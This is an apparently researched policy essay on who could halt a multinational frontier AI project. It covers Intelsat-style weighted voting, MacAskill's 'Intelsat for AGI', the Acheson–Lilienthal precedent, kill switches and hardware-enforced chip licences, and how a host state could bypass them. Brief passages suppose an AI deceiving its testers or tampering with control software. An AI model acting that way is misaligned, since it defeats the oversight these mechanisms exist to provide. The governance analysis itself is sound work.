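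The project's purpose might make it harder to halt than its structure does. Abecassis and colleagues say that time to act is running out and that latecomers risk lasting weakness. A partnership founded on that argument would find it hard to pause while its competitors continued. Abecassis and colleagues also expect members' differing interests to make it hard for the partnership to withhold its technology from others, and they welcome this because it would spread access. The same differences could make it hard for members to agree to withdraw a dangerous model.

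However, they want the partnership to focus on new methods rather than match American spending, and to make reliability its selling point. A laboratory whose customers pay for reliability has a commercial reason to stop when a model proves unreliable. That reason is strongest when customers would notice the fault, and weaker when a model performs well but might escape control.

### What the EU has set up

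By early December 2026 the EU had several smaller initiatives but nothing on the scale of either plan. The closest, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), is a non-profit with €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). That averages €160 million a year, whereas the Centre for Future Generations called for at least €10 billion a year from all sources.

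MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* appears to describe an earlier stage of the same project. It lists AI agents, reinforcement learning, robotics and other "physical AI", and models of how the world behaves among the project's first research priorities. American and Chinese companies also compete in these areas, so EFAI looks more like an attempt to catch up than a safety institute.

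Larger data centres are taking longer than expected. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. The EU now plans seven, but it only opened its call for them in July 2026 (Euronews, 2026, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*). By mid-November, when EU leaders met in Dublin for their first AI summit, the plan was stalling (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*).

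The Commission has also launched RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) describes a scheme in which companies and foundations, including Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind, pledge models, computing time, data or training to scientists. RAISE widens access to AI, and ending it would not stop any frontier training.

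Hoos and Irgens, who support a CERN for AI, say in *The European Commission is playing with words* that researchers have been calling for one for nearly ten years and that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of it. Both sit on the board of CAIRNE, a European network of AI laboratories, and Hoos is also one of the Blueprint's 29 contributors.

### Whether a CERN for AI distracts from binding limits

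Some people who want strict international limits on AI think that a CERN for AI is a distraction. They argue that the leading companies and their governments are very unlikely to accept the version that would do most for safety, which is a pause combined with a merger of those companies' projects. Governments might fund a new laboratory that tries to catch up, but these critics expect that, without a pause elsewhere, it would stay two or three generations of models behind and change little about the risks. They think a centre purely for safety research would be more useful, but that the main shortage is of enforcement and political will rather than research. They want governments to agree first on "red lines", meaning things that no developer may do, and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

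EFAI's small budget fits this prediction. There is also some evidence that governments become less willing to regulate AI when they have a developer to protect. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, and many observers thought they did so partly to protect two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. A jointly owned laboratory could give more governments the same reason to resist regulation.

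The best reply is that limits and laboratories depend on each other. A rule against training beyond some point until it is safe requires somebody to find out how to make it safe. Juijn and colleagues argue that Europe can't leave this unsolved scientific problem to profit-driven foreign companies or rely on regulation alone. A public laboratory might be better placed to work on it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI Initiative* argues, in its commentary on the EU's plans, that a non-profit structure would shield researchers from the pressure to "release or perish". The nuclear precedent is also less clear-cut than the objection implies. The IAEA, whose tasks included promoting civilian nuclear technology, began work in 1957, 11 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature.

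This reply makes a good case for publicly funded safety research but a weaker one for joining the race. The case for joining also needs Abecassis and colleagues' claim that states with their own frontier models would have more say over international rules. That claim is plausible, since the US and China have little reason to make concessions to countries that have nothing to withhold. But states would gain this influence only if they got close to the frontier, which would take far more money than Europe has committed, and were then willing to trade some of their progress for an agreement.

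Governments that want both a joint laboratory and a treaty limiting AI could hold the laboratory to the limits they propose for everyone else. If they want the treaty to forbid training past a certain capability without proof that the system can be controlled, they could put that rule in the laboratory's charter now and let independent experts enforce it. The rule would barely restrict the laboratory while it was well behind the frontier, and members would probably find it much harder to agree on once a training run was close to the limit.

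## Weighted votes in Intelsat and in the plan for an Intelsat for AGI

A state that could build AGI by itself has little reason to join a project in which it would have one vote among many, as at CERN. In the early 1960s, the US had the technology and money to build a worldwide communications satellite system alone, but it set one up with other countries and gave them votes in proportion to their shares. That venture, Intelsat, is the model for a plan that would give the US slightly more than half the votes in a multinational AGI project.

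### Why the US shared its satellites

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person into space in April 1961. Two days later, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), President Kennedy asked his aides how the US could win the space race, and he soon committed the country to a moon landing and a global satellite network. His government also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private system, which would probably have served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with three presidential appointees among its 15 directors, to build the network with foreign partners.

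The partners had some leverage because the network needed radio frequencies and ground stations around the world. The European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc instead, and the US insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The countries signed interim agreements in August 1964. The first satellite was launched in April 1965, and by 1969 the network reached every continent.

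Each Intelsat member had a quota, which set its share of both the costs and the votes. The negotiators based the quotas on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of calls to places like Hawaii and Guam.

Forethought puts the initial US share at 60.1%, but the correct figure is probably 61%. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the British printing of the treaty, lists 61% for the US, and its 19 quotas add up to exactly 100% only with that figure. The difference matters because the treaty reserved up to 17% for countries that joined later and reduced everyone else's quota proportionally. The full reduction would have cut a 60.1% share to 49.9%, short of a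 majority, but a 61% share only to 50.6%, which fits Forethought's statement that the US could never drop below 50.5%.

### What the allies could block, and for how long

Intelsat's members had to try for unanimity first. If they failed, a simple majority settled most matters, and the US held a majority by itself. But on 14 kinds of decision, the US also needed the support of partners with at least 12.5% of the votes. Those decisions included the type of satellite, the budget, launches and contracts above $500,000.

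To approve a launch that the European governments opposed, the US needed 73.5% of the votes, which was 12.5% more than it held. With Canada, Australia and Japan it had only 69.5%, so the 15 European members could block the launch if they stayed together. Britain, France and West Germany couldn't block it alone, because the US could get the remaining 12.5% from other members.

A European block might last only 60 days. After that, the share of votes the US needed from its partners fell from 12.5% to 8.5% for some decisions, and Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them. If any one of the three sided with Europe, the block continued. The lower requirement applied only to decisions on the type of satellite, budgets, contracts and launches during the system's early phases, up to the basic global coverage that members expected in 1967. Later improvements needed the full 12.5%, however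 long the dispute lasted.

The governing committee also couldn't meet unless partners with 8.5% of the votes attended. Europe and one other ally could therefore have prevented any formal decision by staying away.

These rules let the allies stop new work, because the committee had to approve each satellite launch. They had much less power over satellites already in orbit. An order to switch one off would have been an ordinary decision, which the US could defeat alone. COMSAT, which managed the system and cast the American vote, would also have had to carry out the order.

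The allies' power could also shrink as Intelsat grew. If newcomers took up their full 17%, the US could get the 12.5% it needed from their votes alone and overrule every original partner.

Forethought notes that, in practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The voting rules may have encouraged the US to consult its partners early. But members also had less to fight about than they would in an AGI project, because a 60-day delay to a satellite was only a nuisance for the US and nobody feared losing control of the satellite.

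### The terms of 1973

The interim agreements favoured the US, which in return promised to renegotiate them. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' position. The US was willing to give up influence later because it cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite.

The new terms took effect in February 1973, about three years later than the 1964 treaty had intended. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), no member of the board of governors could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much its country used the system. The board shared any excess equally among the other governors. A substantive decision needed one of two things:

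- the support of at least four governors who together had two thirds of the votes
- the support of all the governors except three, however few votes they had.

The second route limited the American veto. With 40% of the votes, the US could still prevent the others from reaching two thirds. But on a board of 20, any 17 governors could overrule it, so the US needed the support of at least three other governors to block a decision.

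Management also moved from COMSAT to a director general, whom the board appointed and could dismiss for cause. COMSAT remained the manager during a transition that lasted until 1979. Under the new arrangement, the person who had to carry out the board's orders no longer worked for COMSAT, the largest shareholder.

Intelsat had an assembly in which every member state had one vote, but it had little power to stop anything. The agreement barred each of Intelsat's bodies from delaying or interfering with another's work, and the board was responsible for running the satellites. A similar clause in an AGI charter would prevent an assembly of all members from halting a training run unless the charter specifically gave it that power.

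### Who would own the AGI project

In *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher and senior research fellow at Forethought, proposes nine founding members for an "Intelsat for AGI". Five are the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence through the "Five Eyes" arrangement. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because the US needs their companies to make advanced chips.

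MacAskill assumes that the US wouldn't accept China as a founder, but China could buy in later as an ordinary member. To improve the chances that it will, he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, even though Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips. He concedes that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way for other countries to get a meaningful say over AGI.

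Members would invest in the project and receive a share of its profits. The plan divides the equity, or ownership, as follows:

| Shareholders | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| The US | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for countries that are not members |
| Later buyers, in stages | 23% | Only if the buyer is a country |

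A country is in good standing if it doesn't attack the members or train frontier models without the project's permission. The plan would divide half of the 10% equally among these countries and the other half by population. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board of governors. The eight smaller founders would average just under 2%, so a founder with a small economy, such as New Zealand, might not get a seat.

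The project would hire one or more AI companies, and MacAskill mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place. The contractor would have much the same position as COMSAT. It would probably be an American company, and its staff would have to carry out any order to halt.

Under the plan for an Intelsat for AGI, a simple majority of votes would settle most matters. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

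### Who could halt training by vote

The draft treaty in Forethought's note lists the major decisions, which include choosing the company that develops the AI, limiting the values and loyalties it may have, deploying a model, releasing its weights, amending the treaty and enforcing the members' agreements. The list does not include starting, pausing or stopping a training run.

A halt would therefore be an ordinary decision. The US could order one with its 52%, and could defeat any motion to halt even if every other shareholder had a vote and supported the motion. Under the original Intelsat rules, the allies had a say over every launch and every large contract. MacAskill's plan gives them less influence over the project's central activity than the 1964 treaty did.

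Adding "halting a training run" to the list of major decisions would make a run harder to halt. The US could no longer halt one alone, and the other members, who have at most 48% of the votes, still couldn't do so without the US. To help the other members, the treaty would have to make *approving* a run a major decision.

The next table compares these rules. It assumes that countries buy all the shares on offer and that every share carries a vote. The two right-hand columns differ because major decisions require the founders' agreement in MacAskill's summary but only two thirds of the votes in the draft treaty.

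| How the treaty treats training | Who can stop it if founders must also agree | Who can stop it if only votes count |
|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary decision | The US alone | The US alone |
| A halt is a major decision | The US and at least five other founders, with two thirds of the votes | The US and countries with another 14.7% of the votes |
| Each run needs approval as a major decision | The US alone, any four founders, or other countries with more than a third of the votes | The US alone, or other countries with more than a third of the votes |

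Letting any four founders block a run would be a strong check on the project, perhaps too strong for the US to accept. If a run cost $1 trillion, the US would pay $520 billion, yet four of the smaller founders, paying about $75 billion between them, could stop it or demand concessions for their consent.

Intelsat's 60-day rule offers a compromise. Four founders could delay a run for two months while independent experts examined the evidence. After that, a lower voting threshold would apply. The allies would lose the final say, but they would get time to persuade the US, and the US would know that a small group couldn't hold up the project indefinitely.

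The existing list gives the allies some indirect ways to slow the work. They could refuse to approve a contractor, and if contracts were short, they could refuse again at each renewal. They could also refuse to let the project deploy a model. This power might be important near AGI, when much of the danger could come from using a model inside the project to do AI research. But the draft doesn't define deployment. If the word covers only release to outside customers, the project could keep using the model internally without approval.

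The US could also let its own companies keep training during a halt. Members may not train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project without the project's approval. This limit is a thousand times MAGIC's, and probably close to the size of the largest recent runs. Neither granting approval nor changing the limit is a major decision, so the US could do both with its own votes. The draft requires oversight to verify that such models can't meaningfully automate AI research. Even so, if the US controlled the halt both inside and outside the project, the halt would restrain its partners more than itself.

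### How a scaling policy could bind the US

The draft treaty requires AI development to follow a "responsible scaling policy", which members would adopt by a supermajority of votes. AI companies use this term for policies like Anthropic's, which can provide for a pause in training. This requirement could therefore change who could halt the project.

If every share carried a vote, the US would need another 14.7% of the vote to adopt the policy, so its partners could make their support conditional on a rule for stopping. For example, the policy could require the contractor to suspend training if a model deceived its testers or became able to do most AI research unaided. Training would then stop without a new vote, so the US couldn't block the halt by voting against it.

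Whether this worked would depend on who decided that the condition had been met. If the policy didn't specify who, this would be an ordinary decision, and the US would make it. The draft already has an expert committee decide, if necessary, when the project has reached AGI. A similar committee could judge whether training must stop, as long as the US couldn't replace its members by simple majority.

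The draft also doesn't say what happens before members agree on a policy. If training can't start without one, the partners have strong bargaining power, because the US needs their votes. If training can start anyway, the US can start and wait for them to accept a weak policy. The treaty could settle this by prohibiting any frontier training run until a policy is in force.

Members would also need a rule for changing the policy. If adopting it took a supermajority but suspending it took only a simple majority, the US could suspend it as soon as it became inconvenient. Requiring a supermajority to weaken the policy and a simple majority to tighten it would protect whatever the allies had won at the start, although they still could not tighten it against American opposition.

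A policy that stopped only training might also make development more dangerous once training resumed. In an interview transcript published by 80,000 Hours, MacAskill objects to a general international pause on training partly because developers could keep stockpiling chips, and whoever resumed first could then move much faster than before the pause. A joint project could limit this danger by making its scaling policy cover chip purchases as well as training runs.

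### How the US could reach two thirds alone

All these calculations assume that the US, with 52% of the equity, has 52% of the votes. Its share of the votes could be larger, because companies can buy any of the 23% of the equity on offer and MacAskill gives voting rights only to countries. If companies bought the whole 23% and the members left those shares out of the count, 77% of the equity would carry votes. The US would have 52 of those 77 points, or 67.5% of the votes, which is more than two thirds.

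Under the draft treaty, the US could then make every major decision alone, including choosing the contractor, deploying a model, writing the scaling policy and amending the treaty. The founders' condition in MacAskill's summary would prevent this, because the US would still need five other founders to agree. The draft omits that condition, perhaps by oversight, and so lacks the only protection that doesn't depend on who buys the shares.

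The same thing could happen on the first day. The project would sell the 23% in stages, and if unsold shares didn't count, the US would start with 67.5% even without any corporate buyers. Partner countries could fix this cheaply by buying just over one percentage point of the project's equity, which would bring the US below two thirds.

That remedy assumes that the 10% reserved for countries in good standing carries votes. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, but not as a benefit for countries that stay outside. If none of the 10% carried votes and companies held the 23% on offer, the US would have 52 of the 67 points that carry votes, or 77.6%. Countries would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 points to bring the US share of the vote below two thirds.

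Intelsat's 1964 rule wouldn't have had this problem. It required a fixed number of votes in addition to those of the largest member, so the US always needed partners for important decisions, however large its own share was. An AGI treaty could copy that formula, or require two thirds of all shares, including non-voting ones. It could also copy the 1973 rule and let the governors halt a run if nearly all of them agreed, regardless of their shares. The US would then keep its influence over ordinary business but couldn't continue a run that almost every other member thought was dangerous.

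### Why MacAskill accepts US dominance

MacAskill gives the US most of the votes mainly because he thinks it wouldn't join otherwise. It leads in AI, and he expects it to dominate if there is no joint project, through either its companies or its government. His plan would let the US share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its chip supply, while giving up control over only a few questions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the plan's core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a small number of decisions while the US runs the project from day to day. This should also make the project faster and less bureaucratic.

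MacAskill also counts on the project's lead over its competitors to give it time to pause. He accepts that the larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, but says he would gladly make that trade if it gave the developers more control, including the ability to stop and start. He thinks extra time will be worth more once AI systems can do safety research, because much more of that research could then happen during a pause.

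This is a good argument for having a lead, but not for letting the US alone decide how to use it. MacAskill most wants the option to pause at a late stage, which is also when continuing would offer the US the most power over everyone else. An American president might still choose to stop, especially if no rival was close, but the other members would have to rely on the president to do so.

The feasibility argument is stronger, but Intelsat's history only partly supports it. The US could have built the satellites without its allies, yet it agreed to seek their votes on budgets, contracts and launches. Forethought argues that the US depends on allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, since it needs Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chip-making machines. The allies might therefore be able to insist on a vote over large training runs. But the military stakes are much higher than for a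 commercial satellite network, so the US might be less willing to let others delay it. The allies would also have less leverage once the US had enough chips or its own factories.

The allies also cannot count on improving the terms later, the way the Europeans did in 1973. MacAskill's treaty is an interim arrangement too, which members would replace within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. But the Europeans could wait because the American lead in satellites was likely to shrink. The American lead in AGI might grow, and members could end up renegotiating after the period when a halt mattered most. Allies that want a say over training would therefore need to secure it in the first treaty.

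MacAskill has become less confident in the idea of an Intelsat for AGI. He now thinks it more likely that AI research by AI systems will speed up progress only moderately, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make companies solve alignment. Both would weaken the case for such an unusual project. He doesn't currently plan to continue this line of work.

In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, Wiblin (2026) told MacAskill that some readers found the plan dystopian, and asked how he reconciled a US-led monopoly with his concern about power grabs. MacAskill replied that there was "a huge tension" and called it the main worry about a project of this kind. He still prefers a coalition to a project run by the US alone, because several democracies are unlikely to all become authoritarian. They would also share an interest in writing rules that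 stop the AI from helping any one leader seize power.

His voting rules serve that purpose better than they serve to stop the project. The AI's values and loyalties are on the list of major decisions, so under the founders' condition the US would need the consent of five other founders to make the AI loyal to the US president, though those founders couldn't stop the training run that produced it.

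### What votes can't enforce

Enforcement is a major decision under the draft treaty, so it requires two thirds of the votes. If the US broke the agreement, the other members could not reach that threshold on their own, because they have at most 48%. Barring a member from voting on its own case would solve this in theory. The others could then declare a breach and agree on penalties such as trade restrictions or a chip embargo.

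But a government with sole control of AGI might be able to ignore the penalties. Forethought's 2025 Intelsat study leaves for future work the question of whether it is technically feasible to enforce members' commitments even if one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage. Intelsat offers no guidance, because no member could have used its satellites to overpower the others. MacAskill's later plan tries to address the problem through hardware and encryption, with kill switches for every founder and model weights that no member could unlock alone.

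## Computers spread across members, with a kill switch for each founder

MacAskill's plan for AGI divides the computers among countries and adds kill switches for every founding member. Some American officials proposed a similar division for atomic plants in early 1946, when the US had the world's only atomic bombs and the only plants that made the material for them. They wanted to hand this work to an international authority with plants in several countries, so that a country that seized the plants on its own soil would gain no lasting advantage.

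### Spreading atomic plants to discourage seizure

The idea comes from the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee that commissioned it. David Lilienthal led the consultants who wrote it, among them the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, with a worldwide monopoly on dangerous work such as uranium mining, the production of bomb material and research on atomic explosives. Countries could run safer facilities, such as small research reactors, under licence.

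The consultants thought a UN guard for the authority's plants might be desirable but could be "little more than a token" against the host country's army. They relied instead on distributing the plants and stockpiles to keep a strategic balance among nations, under rules in the authority's charter. If one country seized the plants on its territory, other countries would have similar plants on theirs and need not fall behind.

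Under this arrangement, the host could still have used what it had seized, but other countries could have taken over their own plants and made bombs too. The agreement would then have collapsed into an arms race. Because the host wouldn't have had a long head start in that race, it would have had less reason to seize anything in the first place.

The other countries would also have had some warning. The consultants wanted the authority to keep its stockpiles small and, where practicable, in a form unsuitable for bombs, so a host country would still have needed to do more work after a seizure to build a bomb. Bernard Baruch, who later presented the American plan to the UN, estimated that a country could produce a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

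This balance would have taken years to build, and in the meantime the existing plants would have stayed in the US. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* presents this as an advantage for the US, which would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down during the transition. The other countries would have had to trust the US until their own plants were ready. Partners in an AGI project would face the same problem if the American data centres opened first.

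### What Baruch changed and why the talks failed

President Truman had appointed Baruch, a financier, to represent the US on the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the worldwide distribution of plants but added penalties. The consultants had left out enforcement because they didn't want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a short history from the US Department of Energy. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for five kinds of offence, including the seizure of a plant. He also wanted to stop the five permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to protect violators.

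*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) cites three of his critics who thought the veto hardly mattered: Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary. Wallace pointed out that if one country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, even by going to war. TIME's *Atomic Age* added that a country willing to commit a major violation would probably also refuse to accept its punishment. The same objection applies to an AGI treaty that bars the US from voting on its own breach.

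On 30 December the commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it never did.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would probably have failed even without the quarrel over the veto. The two sides disagreed about who should make the first concession. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of raw materials, which would have revealed Soviet uranium supplies while the US kept its bombs. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted countries to destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect. Stalin also opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union, and international plants there would have brought in foreign staff as well.

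Stalin probably wouldn't have accepted any version of the Baruch Plan. He had launched a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

MacAskill's nine founders are friendly with one another, which removes the worst of these obstacles. But the authority was never created, so nobody knows whether balancing the plants among countries would have deterred a host country.

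### Why the balance is weaker for computers

Under MacAskill's plan, half the project's computers would be in the US and the rest in the eight other founding states, which would have about 6% each on average. He gives the US so much partly to make the plan attractive to it, and partly because electricity is generally cheaper there, and its supply easier to expand, than in many other countries.

An eighth of the total might be enough for atomic weapons but not for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. A small nuclear arsenal can deter a large one, but a country with a small share of the computers might keep falling further behind.

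The eight could pool their computers, but distance would make this harder because the largest training runs normally need very fast connections between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and that the methods are improving rapidly. Those models are still far smaller than frontier ones. To put as much computation as possible into a single run, the project might have to use one site, probably in the US. The partners' computers would then mostly run finished models or smaller experiments.

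A seizure could also benefit the host much sooner. The host of an atomic plant would still have had to make bombs after seizing it, but a seized data centre might already contain a working AGI. The host's partners could keep up only if they had the model weights too.

Dividing the computers is better for the partners than leaving them all in the US. With half the machines and a copy of the weights, they could run the same models and would have something to bargain with. But dividing them does little to help anyone halt the project, because shutting down one country's data centres leaves the rest running.

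### Nine switches but one majority

MacAskill adds the kill switches to guard against a US takeover of the data centres after the project has created AGI. The leadership of every founding member would have access to them.

He doesn't say whether one government could act alone, whether each switch would cover every data centre, or whether the machines could restart afterwards. The most natural reading is that any founder could stop everything. If all nine had to agree, the US could prevent the others from using the switches against it.

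On that reading, each of nine governments could physically halt the project, but only the US would have the right to, because a halt is an ordinary decision and the US has 52% of the votes. If the Dutch government proposed a halt, lost the vote and then used its switch, training would stop, but the Dutch would have overridden a lawful decision. MacAskill intends the switches for cases where the US breaks the agreement, and voting to continue a training run doesn't break it.

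The draft treaty that accompanies the plan doesn't resolve this conflict, because it keeps the equal division of computers but never mentions switches. A founder would still have ordinary control over the data centres on its own territory, but the treaty would give it no means of stopping the American ones. If the engineers built the switches anyway, using them might be unlawful, because enforcement requires two thirds of the votes and the US could argue that a founder acting alone had no authority. The treaty would need a clause specifying when a founder may use its switch.

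Members could also require several founders to act together. If any three of the nine could stop the computers, the US would have to prevent six of the other eight from acting, so the switches would still be hard to defeat. Mistaken or malicious stops would be much rarer. If each member again had an invented 5% chance per year of trying to stop the project for a bad reason, the chance that at least three of the nine would try in the same year would be below 1%, compared with about 37% for at least one. Governments influence one another, so the true figure for three would be higher, but the improvement would probably still be large.

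### Finnveden's variant

MacAskill thinks the US plausibly wouldn't accept the switches. He mentions a more palatable alternative suggested by the researcher Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a specific fraction of the project's chips and could destroy its own chips, but not anyone else's, at any time if it thought others were breaking the agreement.

The protection this gives depends on how many chips each founder owns. If the founders owned chips in proportion to their investments, the US would own about 78% and the other eight about 22% combined. If each founder owned the chips on its own territory, the eight would own half. MacAskill doesn't choose a division.

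He also doesn't say where each founder's chips would be, which may matter more. If the US seized the data centres on its soil, Japan would gain nothing by destroying chips in Japan. But if Japan and the other partners owned half the chips in the American data centres, they could destroy those and leave the US with only a quarter of the project's total. They would have to do it remotely, though, on machines the US physically held.

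Destroying the machines is also more drastic than switching them off. No founder would lightly destroy chips worth billions of dollars, so false alarms should be rare. For the same reason, a founder might hesitate when the evidence of a breach was strong but incomplete, and the US could exploit that hesitation.

### What three disputes would leave running

The table compares the two designs, assuming that any founder can stop every computer under MacAskill's switches, that each founder owns the chips on its own territory under Finnveden's variant, and that all the mechanisms work.

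| Dispute | Still running under MacAskill's switches | Still running under Finnveden's variant |
|---|---|---|
| The US expels the other members | Nothing, if another founder acts in time | The American half, and whatever the partners keep of theirs |
| Most members want a halt and the US refuses | Nothing | The American half |
| One small member tries to stop everything | Nothing | About 94% of the chips |

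**The US expels the other members.** An American government that planned a takeover would probably try to disable its partners' switches first. If it succeeded and its own switch still worked abroad, it could turn off the partners' half of the computers and keep its own running. This would destroy the balance that dividing the computers was supposed to create. Finnveden's variant avoids this danger because the US can't disable anyone else's chips.

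The partners would do better to keep the chips on their own soil than to destroy them, because a partner that destroyed its computers in protest would only increase the American lead. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* similarly relied on other countries still having working plants after a seizure.

Neither design covers American computers outside the project, which could be numerous. If the US had copied the weights, it could run the AGI on those computers even after its partners had shut down every project data centre. The shutdown would delay the US, which might also lose its next training run. MacAskill would therefore also divide access to the weights.

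**Most members want a halt and the US refuses.** Suppose all eight other founders think a training run has become too dangerous, and the US outvotes them. With MacAskill's kill switches, any one of them could still stop the run, but the plan doesn't specify who could restart it. If restarting were an ordinary decision, the US would win that vote too, and another founder could stop the run again the next day. The US might then remove the switches from its data centres. Because the switches aren't in the draft treaty, the US could say it had broken no promise.

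Finnveden's variant gives the eight very little in this dispute. It lets them destroy their chips if they think others are breaking the agreement, but the US wouldn't break it by winning a vote. If they destroyed the chips anyway, a run spread evenly across all the project's chips would take about twice as long on the remaining American half. A run entirely on American soil wouldn't slow down. In both cases, the eight would lose their computers because they were worried about the model, and the US could continue with its own.

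Under MacAskill's switches, even a small member such as New Zealand could stop a training run that cost $1 trillion. The stop might come because New Zealand had found a danger that the others had missed, because it wanted a concession, or because hackers had taken control of its switch. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* objects that kill switches create single points of failure. The company has a commercial interest in selling chips without them, but its objection applies well to this design, because an attacker would need to compromise only one of nine governments.

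The plan gives no time limit for such a stop and no procedure for reviewing it. Members could borrow Intelsat's time limit, after which a stop would need wider support. A false alarm would then cause only a fairly short delay, but the US could also wait out a stop if the other members failed to take the warning behind it seriously.

Finnveden's variant handles this dispute much better. If an average founder destroyed its chips, a run that used every chip would take about 7% longer. The founder would lose its own property, so it would have little reason to destroy the chips just to extract a concession.

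### Whether a switch works on chips that the host holds

These outcomes depend on mechanisms that still work after a host turns against its partners. A host could cut an outside line or expel foreign officials, so researchers have tried to build the control into the chips.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that need valid authorisation to run. Versions of this technology already exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries would also have to coordinate to put such controls in all cutting-edge chips. If only the project's chips had them, a host could move its work to chips without them.

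Expiring licences are one way to provide the authorisation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes cryptographic keys that each unlock a set amount of computation. When a chip has used that amount, it shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents such licences as a pause button that works after the chips have been sold. The keys could arrive on physical media, so even a data centre with no internet connection could use them.

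Expiring licences protect against a host seizing the computers better than a switch that waits for an order to stop. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes such a switch, which disables or slows the computers when an outside monitor sends a signal. The switch operates separately from the software that an AI might tamper with, but a host could block the signal and keep the machines running. With expiring licences, a host that cut off its partners would also cut off its supply of new keys.

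The host could still use whatever remained of the current licence. If each licence covered 30 days and the host seized the data centres just after a renewal, it could complete a third of a 90-day training run. With weekly licences it could complete about 8%. Shorter licences give better protection, but they make it more likely that a late renewal interrupts legitimate work.

A government that holds the chips can also attack the locks, and it has far more time and equipment than an ordinary thief. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists protection against physical attacks, potentially by states, as a problem that still needs work. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of independent security blocks into each chip, so that defeating a few achieves little. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million transistors,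 about 0.5% of the number in an Nvidia H100. Manufacturers couldn't add the blocks to existing chips, however.

Ansari assessed 20 hardware controls and concluded that both off-switches and remote disabling still need research and development. Today's commercial chips have some of the necessary security features but still fall well short of protecting against a state with physical access, though the gap is narrowing. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the controls, and that widespread use would take another four years.

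A joint project could move faster than the rest of the market by ordering new chips for its own data centres. Even then, on that estimate, development that began now would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. MacAskill would ideally like the project's very large training runs to start fairly soon, so they might begin on chips without reliable locks.

The partners would also have to trust the locks. An American company would probably design the chips, and the US government might secretly require it to include a way around the controls. Ansari describes proposals to build the security hardware from open designs, which outsiders could check. The partners could also take apart a random sample of the delivered chips. Several partners supply essential chip-making equipment, which should help them insist on this before the project starts.

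Ansari argues that hardware controls should aim to reveal tampering, much as nuclear inspections do, because making chips completely tamper-proof is unrealistic. This standard is sensible when other countries have time to respond. The 1946 plan was expected to give perhaps a year's warning. If the US broke the locks on a data centre that already held an AGI, its partners might have only weeks. A lock that took months to defeat could still be very valuable, because it would give them time to negotiate or impose sanctions.

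### A licence that several founders must renew

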